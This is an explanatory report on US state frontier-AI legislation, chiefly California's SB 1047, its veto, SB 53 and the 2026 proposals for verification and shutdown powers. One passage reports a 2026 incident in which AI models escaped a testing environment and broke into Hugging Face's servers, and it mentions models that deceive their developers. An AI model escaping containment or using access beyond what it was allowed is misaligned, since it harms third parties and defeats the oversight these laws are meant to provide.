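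Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that money motivated its funders or grantees. He said the OpenAI grant supported safety work and gave Open Philanthropy no shares in the company. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most and so help smaller ones.

On balance, the state laws support Levine's side of that last argument, because none of the three requires a license and their heavier duties don't apply to smaller developers. Raji's concern is still partly valid, since a firm just over the revenue threshold would find audits and paperwork harder to afford than OpenAI does. State legislation overall gives less support to her worry about distraction, as only two of the AI laws enacted in 2025 concerned frontier models.

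The Washington Examiner made a different complaint in April 2026, when Encode and the Secure AI Project were backing bills in Republican states, saying that both groups had ties to the left. For Encode, it pointed to Omidyar, to unnamed "major Democratic donors" and to staff who had worked for Democrats, including Revanur, a former intern for Representative Cori Bush of Missouri. For the Secure AI Project, it noted that Beckstead had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, where the group's policy director had also worked. It added that Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor.

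Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with officials of both parties. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project also said it supports Republican and Democratic legislators, and attributed politicians' interest to broad public support for AI safeguards. Neither group names a donor or disputes a funding link in the article.

The evidence of where some of Encode's money comes from is fairly good, but the evidence that this money makes Encode partisan is much weaker. Encode's record includes a deepfake law that President Trump signed, and it has promoted Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican, as well as Democrats such as Pete Buttigieg. The article shows that two leaders of the Secure AI Project once worked for a foundation that a Democratic donor finances. The foundation is a plausible funder of the project, but the article shows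 no grant. Economic Security Project Action is the most clearly progressive sponsor, judging by its causes and the groups it supports, but the article leaves it out, presumably because its AI work is in California.

The filings contain little evidence that a single hidden donor funds all four sponsors. Economic Security Project Action was raising millions of dollars years before the frontier bills, and Encode's named funders include foundations with no particular interest in AI catastrophe. A small circle of donors concerned about such a catastrophe may fund the Action Fund and the Secure AI Project. That would be consistent with what is known about their leaders' careers, but only the two groups' donor lists could confirm it.

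Industry groups also keep some of their funding private. Trade associations do not have to publish what each member pays, and companies can give to 501(c)(4) groups without being named in the recipient's public tax return. A technology trade group such as CCIA has an evident interest in the bills it opposes, but a legislator can judge the Secure AI Project only by its stated aims and its leaders' résumés. The group asks AI companies to publish their safety plans, so opponents can fairly ask why it does not publish the names of its own funders.

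## How was California's SB 1047 written, and why was it vetoed?

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had the outline of a frontier AI bill before he had formal sponsors. He told the law and national security site Lawfare that people he respected at AI labs and start-ups had asked to talk with him about safety, and that he then attended a series of dinners and salons. The guests were enthusiastic about AI but worried that the labs had made only non-binding promises. These gatherings took place in San Francisco in 2023, according to a New York Times article that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten.

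In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill", which states a goal in general terms so that a legislator can collect comments before writing the full text. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, developers of the largest models would have to tell the state how they tested for dangers and how they would respond to any they found, and they would be liable for foreseeable harm. The outline already included CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which Wiener's office traced to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

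This casts doubt on Alexander's story that CalCompute entered the bill through a deal with the AI safety groups. Unless Economic Security California Action had been advising Wiener earlier, the bill already included the CalCompute provision the group wanted when it joined.

### Who wrote the text

Wiener then looked for organizations that could turn the outline into a full bill. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that the senator contacted the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode (then called Encode Justice) to put "technical meat on the bones". Wiener had probably been in touch with the Action Fund's founders even earlier. The Action Fund dates from July 2023, and Calvin told Pirate Wires, a technology news site critical of the bill, that the founders created it after Wiener approached them about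 co-sponsoring.

Opponents made an issue of how much of the bill the Action Fund wrote. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball argued that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name". Calvin says the Action Fund gave technical advice, and Wiener and his staff made the final decision on every provision. These accounts can both be true. The sponsors certainly knew the details, since Assembly staff credited the explanation of one obscure exemption's purpose to "the author and sponsors".

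The other two sponsors had different reasons for joining. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced SB 1047 in February 2024 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*. In it, Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, spoke of protecting her generation and later ones from the risks of large AI systems. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke mainly about CalCompute and corporate dominance, her group's usual concern, and hardly mentioned danger.

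### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By June 2024 the bill also required the training to cost more than $100 million. No model qualified at the time, because the most advanced ones had used roughly a tenth of that computation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on June 18.

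The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. In the June version, a developer had to:

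- protect the model from theft and misuse before starting to train it
- build in the ability to shut down training and every copy under its control
- write and follow a safety and security protocol, which set out the tests it would run and the conditions for a shutdown
- keep the model off the market if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

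The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. The attorney general could have sued for damages and, after harm or an imminent threat, asked a court to order a shutdown. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

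### How the text changed

Legislators amended the bill repeatedly in 2024, mostly to meet objections from industry.

| Change | When | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum training cost of $100 million | Between April and June | Critics who feared the bill would reach start-ups |
| End of the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe | June | The California Chamber of Commerce attacked the exemption; the Assembly privacy committee abolished it |
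| Shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | June | Open-source developers and the Chamber of Commerce |
| Compulsory outside audits | June | The Assembly privacy committee |
| End of certification under penalty of perjury | By mid-August | Industry critics, including the trade group Chamber of Progress |
| Removal of the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | August | Anthropic, and legislators who wanted to save money |

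The Chamber of Commerce's objection to the exemption backfired. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described a version of the bill that let developers avoid most duties by determining, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber called this a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model that did not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that the provision made little sense and removed the exemption, so every covered developer had to assess its model's risks.

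The June amendments made audits mandatory starting in 2028, and a later draft, which LegiPlex summarizes, moved the start up to January 2026.

Anthropic had the most visible influence of any company. It wrote that it would support the bill if legislators made certain changes; Calvin stressed that it had been neutral until then, not opposed. According to The Nation (2024), it mainly asked legislators to replace what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement" with a model based on deterrence. Developers would write their own safety plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener liked most of the company's proposals but hesitated over this one.

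Calvin said in August that the legislature had made "a good fraction" of the changes, though sometimes in a different form. According to the podcast host's summary of the August 23 text, a developer faced liability and fines if it broke the rules and its model then caused critical harm, which is fairly close to what Anthropic wanted. The company eventually said the bill was good on balance but did not formally join the coalition.

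### The sponsors' campaign

The sponsors needed to show that people outside AI safety circles wanted the bill. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety testified before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. Legislators also heard from inside the industry through the analysis for the June hearing, which opened with a public letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That letter was not about SB 1047, but employees of AI companies later wrote one that was.

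By the end, the coalition supporting SB 1047 was large. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists more than 70 academic researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. It also lists the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the state labor federation, over 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and the start-ups Imbue and Notion.

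These supporters had different goals. Alexander noted that SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor was mostly about software copying actors' voices and taking their work, which SB 1047 did not address. But the list refutes Ball's claim that almost everyone outside the effective altruism movement opposed the bill.

### The polls

The sponsors' most quoted figure was 77% support for SB 1047 among California voters. Their joint release lists it among the bill's supporters but omits the question, the pollster and the date, so readers cannot tell whether respondents heard any argument against the bill. As with the Utah poll, the answers probably depended on how the pollster described the bill, and a promise of safety tests on dangerous technology easily attracts support.

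Opponents published their own poll. Alexander called it biased and parodied its wording as a question about a horrible bill that would create a giant bureaucracy. His parody isn't evidence of the poll's actual wording, but his complaint about bias also applies to the 77% figure when it is given without explanation.

People from both sides then agreed on a poll question, and 62% of Californians favored the bill while 25% opposed it. These are the best figures available, since neither side could slant the wording alone. Support was 15 points lower than in the sponsors' poll. Alexander reports that it was strong among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers.

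Even the lower figure is weak evidence of how much voters cared. According to the sponsors, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill. In a state of about 39 million, a governor could reasonably conclude that a veto would lose him few votes.

### The case against the bill

Opponents included Google, Meta and OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, and trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Some attacked the bill's sponsors rather than its text. When someone posted a list of supporting organizations with ties to effective altruism, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things," according to Fortune (2024). Other critics called the bill a scheme by the largest AI companies to shut out rivals, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the opposition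 of Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Start-up founders campaigned hard against the bill from June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported. Some venture capital firms spread rumors that it would send founders to jail, according to Zeff's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025). The rumor had some basis in the early text, which required developers to certify their models under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, as the Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* noted.

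Calvin answered that perjury means lying on purpose, and that a company spending $100 million to train one model could afford to test it. The threat of a perjury charge was never real for an ordinary start-up, and it was gone from the bill by mid-August.

The Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill's vague duties would drive companies out of the state and that the bill restricted speech, because courts have treated computer code as speech. Calvin replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, since it covered any company doing business in California, and that compliance would probably cost a single-digit percentage of a model's training budget. The sponsors based that estimate on conversations with people who knew the work, so it is informed but not independent.

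#### Open-source models

Open-source developers raised an objection that was harder to answer. They publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and modify the model, and they feared that the original developer would be liable for what others did with the modified copies. Ball predicted "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI".

The Assembly committee supplied some of the best evidence for this worry, even though it supported the bill. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had added nearly a third as much training as the original. OpenAI's documentation suggested that a model's behavior begins to change after further training on about 200,000 tokens, or pieces of words. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee's staff doubted that a developer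 could guarantee safety across so many possible changes, and proposed letting the new regulator adjust the threshold from 2027. Later drafts passed responsibility to anyone who spent $10 million or more on modifying a model.

Calvin accepted that critics raised this objection in good faith. He argued that the bill asked for "reasonable care", a standard from ordinary negligence law, and did not hold developers responsible for every misuse. He imagined Meta testing a future model, finding that it could easily break into critical infrastructure, and adding a safeguard that someone could remove very cheaply. He argued that Meta should not then be able to disclaim all responsibility, and that it might not be able to under existing law either.

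SB 1047 would have given developers a reason to keep their most dangerous models private if they could not make the safeguards hard to remove. Calvin thought that was right for models capable of catastrophe, while opponents thought the benefits of open release mattered more. Nobody knew how a court would define reasonable care for a downloadable model, so the opponents' fear that the bill would discourage open release was plausible even if liability would have been rare.

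#### Congress and the researchers who wanted a different bill

Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven House colleagues signed a letter against it, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. She thought the federal government should handle the subject and that it was too early for a statute. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he would love a single federal law but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one.

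Pelosi relied on a letter by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Calvin said Li was wrong on one point, because the shutdown duty did not apply to open-source copies outside the developer's control. According to an article that Alexander quotes, Li had founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, but neither her Fortune article nor Pelosi's statement mentioned this.

Some researchers instead objected to the bill's focus. Alex Hanna of Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google ethics researchers, told KQED that legislators were too concerned with existential risk. She would rather have banned facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination. Wiener's office had conceded in February that the bill would not address all of AI's harms. A separate bill on discriminatory AI failed that year after lobbying by many of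 the same companies.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024 Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. His organization was sponsoring a bill that would require outside audits of AI models, and he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools and had just launched publicly. The site argued that he could profit from a market he had helped create.

Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accounting firm's, to check whether a developer had kept its promises, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. Pirate Wires countered that such auditors would need test results, which Gray Swan's software could produce. On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that its business did not depend on the bill, that it took no position on it, and that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake and continue as an unpaid adviser.

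The April version asked developers only to conduct audits "as appropriate". The Assembly committee made outside audits compulsory two months later, so Hendrycks could not have counted on that requirement when the sponsors helped write the first text. But the bill had always required safety testing, and more testing would tend to help a company selling testing tools. The conflict of interest was real but modest, and selling the stake removed it. The stake was also worth far less than the $20 million that Alexander first reported. Alexander later corrected this in a footnote, saying Hendrycks had told him that he had turned down equity of that value in Musk's company xAI.

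### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the amendments 29 to 9 the next day, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Alexander gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. California lets members change their votes after a roll call, which may explain the differences.

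Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine while the bill became milder. Calvin had noticed the same pattern outside the legislature and suspected that many opponents cared less about the bill's details than about stopping any state from regulating AI models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because it covered models according to their cost and size instead of the actual risks of their use. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that this "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The same day, he announced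 a group of experts to advise the state on AI.

Newsom's concern about small models was reasonable. Calvin had already admitted that the bill would miss some dangerous ones. He argued that no state law could keep a dangerous model from spreading if it cost only $10,000 to train, so a law should concentrate on the few companies it could influence. Newsom offered no other way to deal with cheap models in his message.

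The threshold probably was not the main reason for the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same threshold but not the shutdown requirement or the new liability. Companies had fought those two provisions hardest, and his signing of SB 53 suggests that they mattered more to him than his veto message implied.

Alexander blamed lobbying by wealthy investors, especially Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election. He wrote that Conway "apparently" lobbied against the bill, but admitted that he did not fully understand why. The donation shows that Conway had access to the governor, but not that he changed the governor's mind.

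### What the sponsors said they learned

Olle blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of a rich technology industry and saw a gap between public opinion and policy. Calvin and Encode's Sunny Gandhi were more hopeful, and said the bill had brought people into AI policy who would stay for the next attempt. All three groups promised to keep working on AI safety legislation.

Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Alexander, who supported the bill, answered that its sponsors had already weakened it without winning over its opponents, and asked Ball to show that any of them would accept a still weaker version. He also argued that the fight had earned the safety movement some trust on the left, where people had suspected it of serving the technology companies.

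Wiener said the governor's criticisms amounted to a claim that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed them while the legislature could still change the text. He planned to work with the governor's experts the following year.

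## How did the sponsors get SB 53 enacted, and what came next in California?

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, it mostly protected employees of AI companies who reported dangers at work. In *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, noted some disappointment among AI safety advocates that the new bill did not require reporting or auditing. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, but the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of rules for frontier models, because the bill barely contained any. Wiener could then amend the bill in the Assembly once Governor Newsom's expert group had reported.

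### Why the sponsors changed

Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

The Action Fund's reason can only be inferred. It was already turning to federal policy, and Nathan Calvin, who had led its work on SB 1047, was at Encode by July 2025. The Action Fund also did not sign on as an ordinary supporter, which would have taken almost no effort. The staff analysis for the September hearing, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), has 56 entries in its list of supporters, three of which are names for Encode. The Action Fund is not listed as a supporter or an opponent. It seems more likely that the group had given up state legislation than that it disliked this particular bill.

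The change also helped the sponsors, because opponents of SB 1047 had emphasized Dan Hendrycks's stake in an AI security company, and he was not among the people presenting SB 53.

### The working group's report

Newsom's expert group was formally called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047, so legislators who had been nervous about that bill could safely cite her.

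The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on June 17. The report endorsed no bill, but MultiState was surprised by how closely its principles matched the final version of SB 1047. Newsom's announcement, Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), presented the report as a contrast to President Trump's attempt to override those laws. After that, it would have been awkward for Newsom to veto a bill that put the report into law.

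The Assembly's staff traced several parts of SB 53 to the report:

- The group compared AI with tobacco, whose makers hid what they knew about cancer, and wanted companies to disclose their risk assessments. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and a report on each new model.
- It recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from others. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents too.
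- It noted that a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law, in which case ordinary whistleblower rules may not apply. SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nothing illegal has happened.
- It wanted officials to be able to change the definition of a covered model as the technology changed. The July text gave the attorney general that power.

Wiener announced the amendments on July 9, about a week after the US Senate rejected the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In the joint announcement (Encode AI, 2025), Calvin, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project all cited the working group. Encode also stressed that the bill turned existing promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties. Wiener wrote "No liability" on social media to sum up how the bill differed from SB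 1047.

The amendments left out one of the group's recommendations, independent checks on companies' claims, and required only that developers disclose how they used outside evaluators. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added yearly audits. According to the committee's staff analysis for that hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the audits would start in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee then passed the bill 10 to 0.

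### What the sponsors gave up in September

Wiener amended the bill again on September 5, days before the final votes. The committee's staff wrote that he had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Before September | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
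| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to handle critical safety risks |
| Assessments of risk from models in internal use | Public | Summaries sent confidentially to the state Office of Emergency Services |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
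| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| City and county rules for frontier models | Not restricted | Barred |

The lower penalty made the law a weaker deterrent. A large developer takes in more than $500 million a year, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been about $10 million even for the cheapest model covered. A company that sells its products partly on safety may care more about its reputation than the fine, but this won't deter a company that doesn't care about its reputation. The lower penalty did let the sponsors answer the charge that the bill would ruin a company over a clerical mistake.

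Removing contractors from SB 53's protections weakened the bill more than the brief mention in the staff's list suggests. Companies hire outside specialists to attack their models and look for dangerous abilities, and the law requires large developers to describe how they use these specialists. The final text does not protect an outside tester who finds that a company has misreported its results. The trade groups, which had argued that ordinary employment law already covered safety complaints, gained a narrower exception to that law.

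Whether assessments of internal use should be secret is harder to judge. Developers often use their most capable models themselves for months before release, and the public knows least about the models during that time. The July text would have required developers to publish these assessments online. The final text instead requires them to send summaries to the state, usually every three months, and exempts the summaries from public records requests. Secrecy may make companies more candid and could keep details of a model's weaknesses from attackers, but the public must now trust a state emergency agency to understand the summaries and act on them.

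The ban on local rules was probably the sponsors' easiest concession, because they had never campaigned at the city level. It gave companies one set of rules for the whole state. It was somewhat at odds with the sponsors' fight against federal preemption, although California was replacing local rules with a state standard, while the moratorium proposed in Congress offered no federal one.

The narrower definition of an incident became important in 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the July 2025 text, developers would have had to report a loss of control that caused financial damage. The law as passed would require a report of the break-in only if it caused a death or injury, or if it fit a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. In his executive order of September 2026, Newsom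 asked for a new definition "covering recently reported incidents", so his office evidently doubted that the existing one did.

Changes to the bill in September also favored the sponsors. The threshold for catastrophic risk fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The bill again covered frontier developers below the new revenue threshold, whom the committee's amendments had excluded, but gave them lighter duties, including reporting incidents.

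### Anthropic, OpenAI and the trade groups

Anthropic, which had been more guarded about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 in September. In its letter to the Assembly committee, it said that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It wrote that SB 53 used disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." It also argued that companies under competitive pressure might cut back their safety programs if no law held them all to the same standard.

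Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading companies already followed. This is good evidence that SB 53 was easy to comply with, but it also gives little reason to think the law would change much at those companies, at least until one of them wanted to drop those practices.

OpenAI did not register a position with the committee. In August 2025 it had written to Newsom asking that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly does this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. A voluntary agreement with looser terms would not qualify.

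No AI developer was on the list of registered opponents, whereas Google, Meta and OpenAI had all fought SB 1047. Trade groups did the objecting instead. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, and made several complaints in a joint letter:

- The $500 million threshold ignored small companies that could build dangerous models, such as China's DeepSeek.
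- The bill did not say who was responsible when someone else modified a model.
- A $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and companies should have 60 days to correct a violation first.
- Fifteen days was too rigid a deadline for reporting an incident that a company was still investigating.
- Sending risk summaries to the state every three months was unnecessary and could expose secrets.

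The first complaint had support, because the working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. But the committee had added the revenue test to protect start-ups, and dropping it would have put the heavier duties on them. The complaint about the deadline was weaker, since the bill lets a developer file a first report and amend it later. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the September concessions, because Wiener had made the internal assessments confidential and the trade groups still objected to them.

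The effect of the concessions is therefore hard to judge. The three groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but kept the position they had held in July, although the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The concessions may have mattered more to Newsom, whose signature the bill needed, than to the people who had asked for them.

A broad coalition supported the bill, including the state labor federation, the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media and the University of California, which may host CalCompute. SAG-AFTRA, which campaigned visibly for SB 1047, was not on the committee's list of supporters. After the legislature passed the bill with votes from both parties, Senator Scott Wiener's office collected praise for it in a release, *What They Are Saying*. Some of the praise comes from the chief executive of Omidyar Network,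 one of the Omidyar philanthropies that have funded Encode, but the release does not mention that connection.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The complaint that the law verifies nothing

Some of the sharpest criticism of SB 53 came from an ally, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which called it a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* argues that the law has no way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also sets no minimum for those promises. A company could announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI adds that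 the law lets no agency update its definitions and gives nobody emergency powers. Even a developer that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under the law to reduce it.

Assembly staff agreed with ARI's reading of the bill on minimum standards, writing that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage risk. ARI's point about abandoned commitments needs some qualification. A developer can lower its standards, but if it changes its framework significantly, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. It must also follow whatever framework is in force and may not mislead the public about it.

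ARI quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough". Its linked source is a social media post by Woodside, whose group sponsored the bill.

The sponsors had promised little beyond disclosure. When they announced the July amendments, Woodside said the point was "visibility" into how developers keep their systems secure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's assessment of the law after a year, makes a fuller case for starting with disclosure. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or act too late if they wait, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence on which the state can base stronger rules. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, is one of its thirteen authors, so the paper is partly a defense of his own idea. The case is still reasonable, provided that someone eventually acts on the evidence. It falls short as a reply to ARI because the evidence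 consists of unchecked company reports, which ARI doubts.

### Private evaluators and a proposed research quota

In September 2026, a year after the Assembly committee thought there were too few auditors, Newsom signed two bills that begin to address that concern. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state process for recognizing independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with the expertise to assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

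Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire such a body. On September 18, the Governor of California asked state officials and outside experts, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whether California should require that, which suggests it doesn't already. The order also requires the state to publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and to complete the first steps under the auditor law by December 1, 2027. The law firm Blank Rome's newsletter, *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download*, describes this as speeding up both laws.

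It is not clear whether Encode, the Secure AI Project or Economic Security California Action took a position on either bill. The best-known advocates of verification organizations come from outside the sponsor groups. They include Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such organizations, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who has long argued for licensed private regulators.

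The groups' positions on another proposal, the Frontier AI Safety Act, are also unclear. Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, wants major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have an independent body verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*.

Unlike SB 53, Becker's approach regulates what companies spend, regardless of what they say about their risks. Safety research is hard to define, however. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company could meet much of the spending quota by relabeling work it would have done anyway. Verification would help only if the verifier had a definition of safety research to apply.

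### The recommendations of November 2026

The executive order gave officials two months to report on four ideas: evaluators stationed inside the labs, independent checks of the documents that SB 53 requires, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of a reportable incident. Four outside experts advised them: Hadfield; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer.

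Newsom released the result on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed verification organizations would test models against them throughout training and use. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also limit how much companies use AI to design more powerful AI.

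The shutdown power goes well beyond SB 1047, which would have required the attorney general to ask a court for an order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency, explains how the power would work. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. Their order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger passed, and then investigate what happened.

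Two of the three sponsors of SB 53 seem to favor Newsom's AI safety framework. In Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Woodside praised mandatory evaluators inside the labs, minimum standards, emergency powers and a correction to which companies the existing laws cover. These match the four gaps in SB 53 that ARI criticized quite closely. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that he also urged Newsom and the legislature to act now. The evidence of Encode's support is less direct. Jason Wolfe, another supporter in the governor's collection, says he backs all the ideas that "Sneha mentions", presumably Sneha Revanur, Encode's president.

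Economic Security California Action has reason to like one part of the plan, whatever its position on the rest. SB 53 created a framework for the CalCompute cluster but made it depend on a later budget decision. The experts suggest paying for the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, so that it would not compete with schools or hospitals for money.

The hardest question is who chooses and pays the auditors. A company that hires its own evaluator can switch to a more lenient one the next year. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports. The experts suggest that lawmakers consider letting state officials assign the work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the section on verification but noted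 that it leaves the legislature to decide who chooses the auditors and who pays them. If lawmakers let companies pick their own evaluators, the new system could add paperwork while repeating some of SB 53's weakness.

None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce new bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers after he takes office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, thinks that is too slow and has asked Newsom for a special session.

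Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly favors the plan, is optimistic about its chances. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he notes that the Assembly speaker calls AI safety a top priority and that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both chambers. He expects the courts to pose a greater danger. But SB 1047 failed to become law despite a large majority, and the new proposals bring back much of what companies fought hardest in that bill. They also lack SB 53's concessions, so the companies that stayed off the opposition list in 2025 have less reason to stay off it again.

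## How was New York's RAISE Act won, and what was given up?

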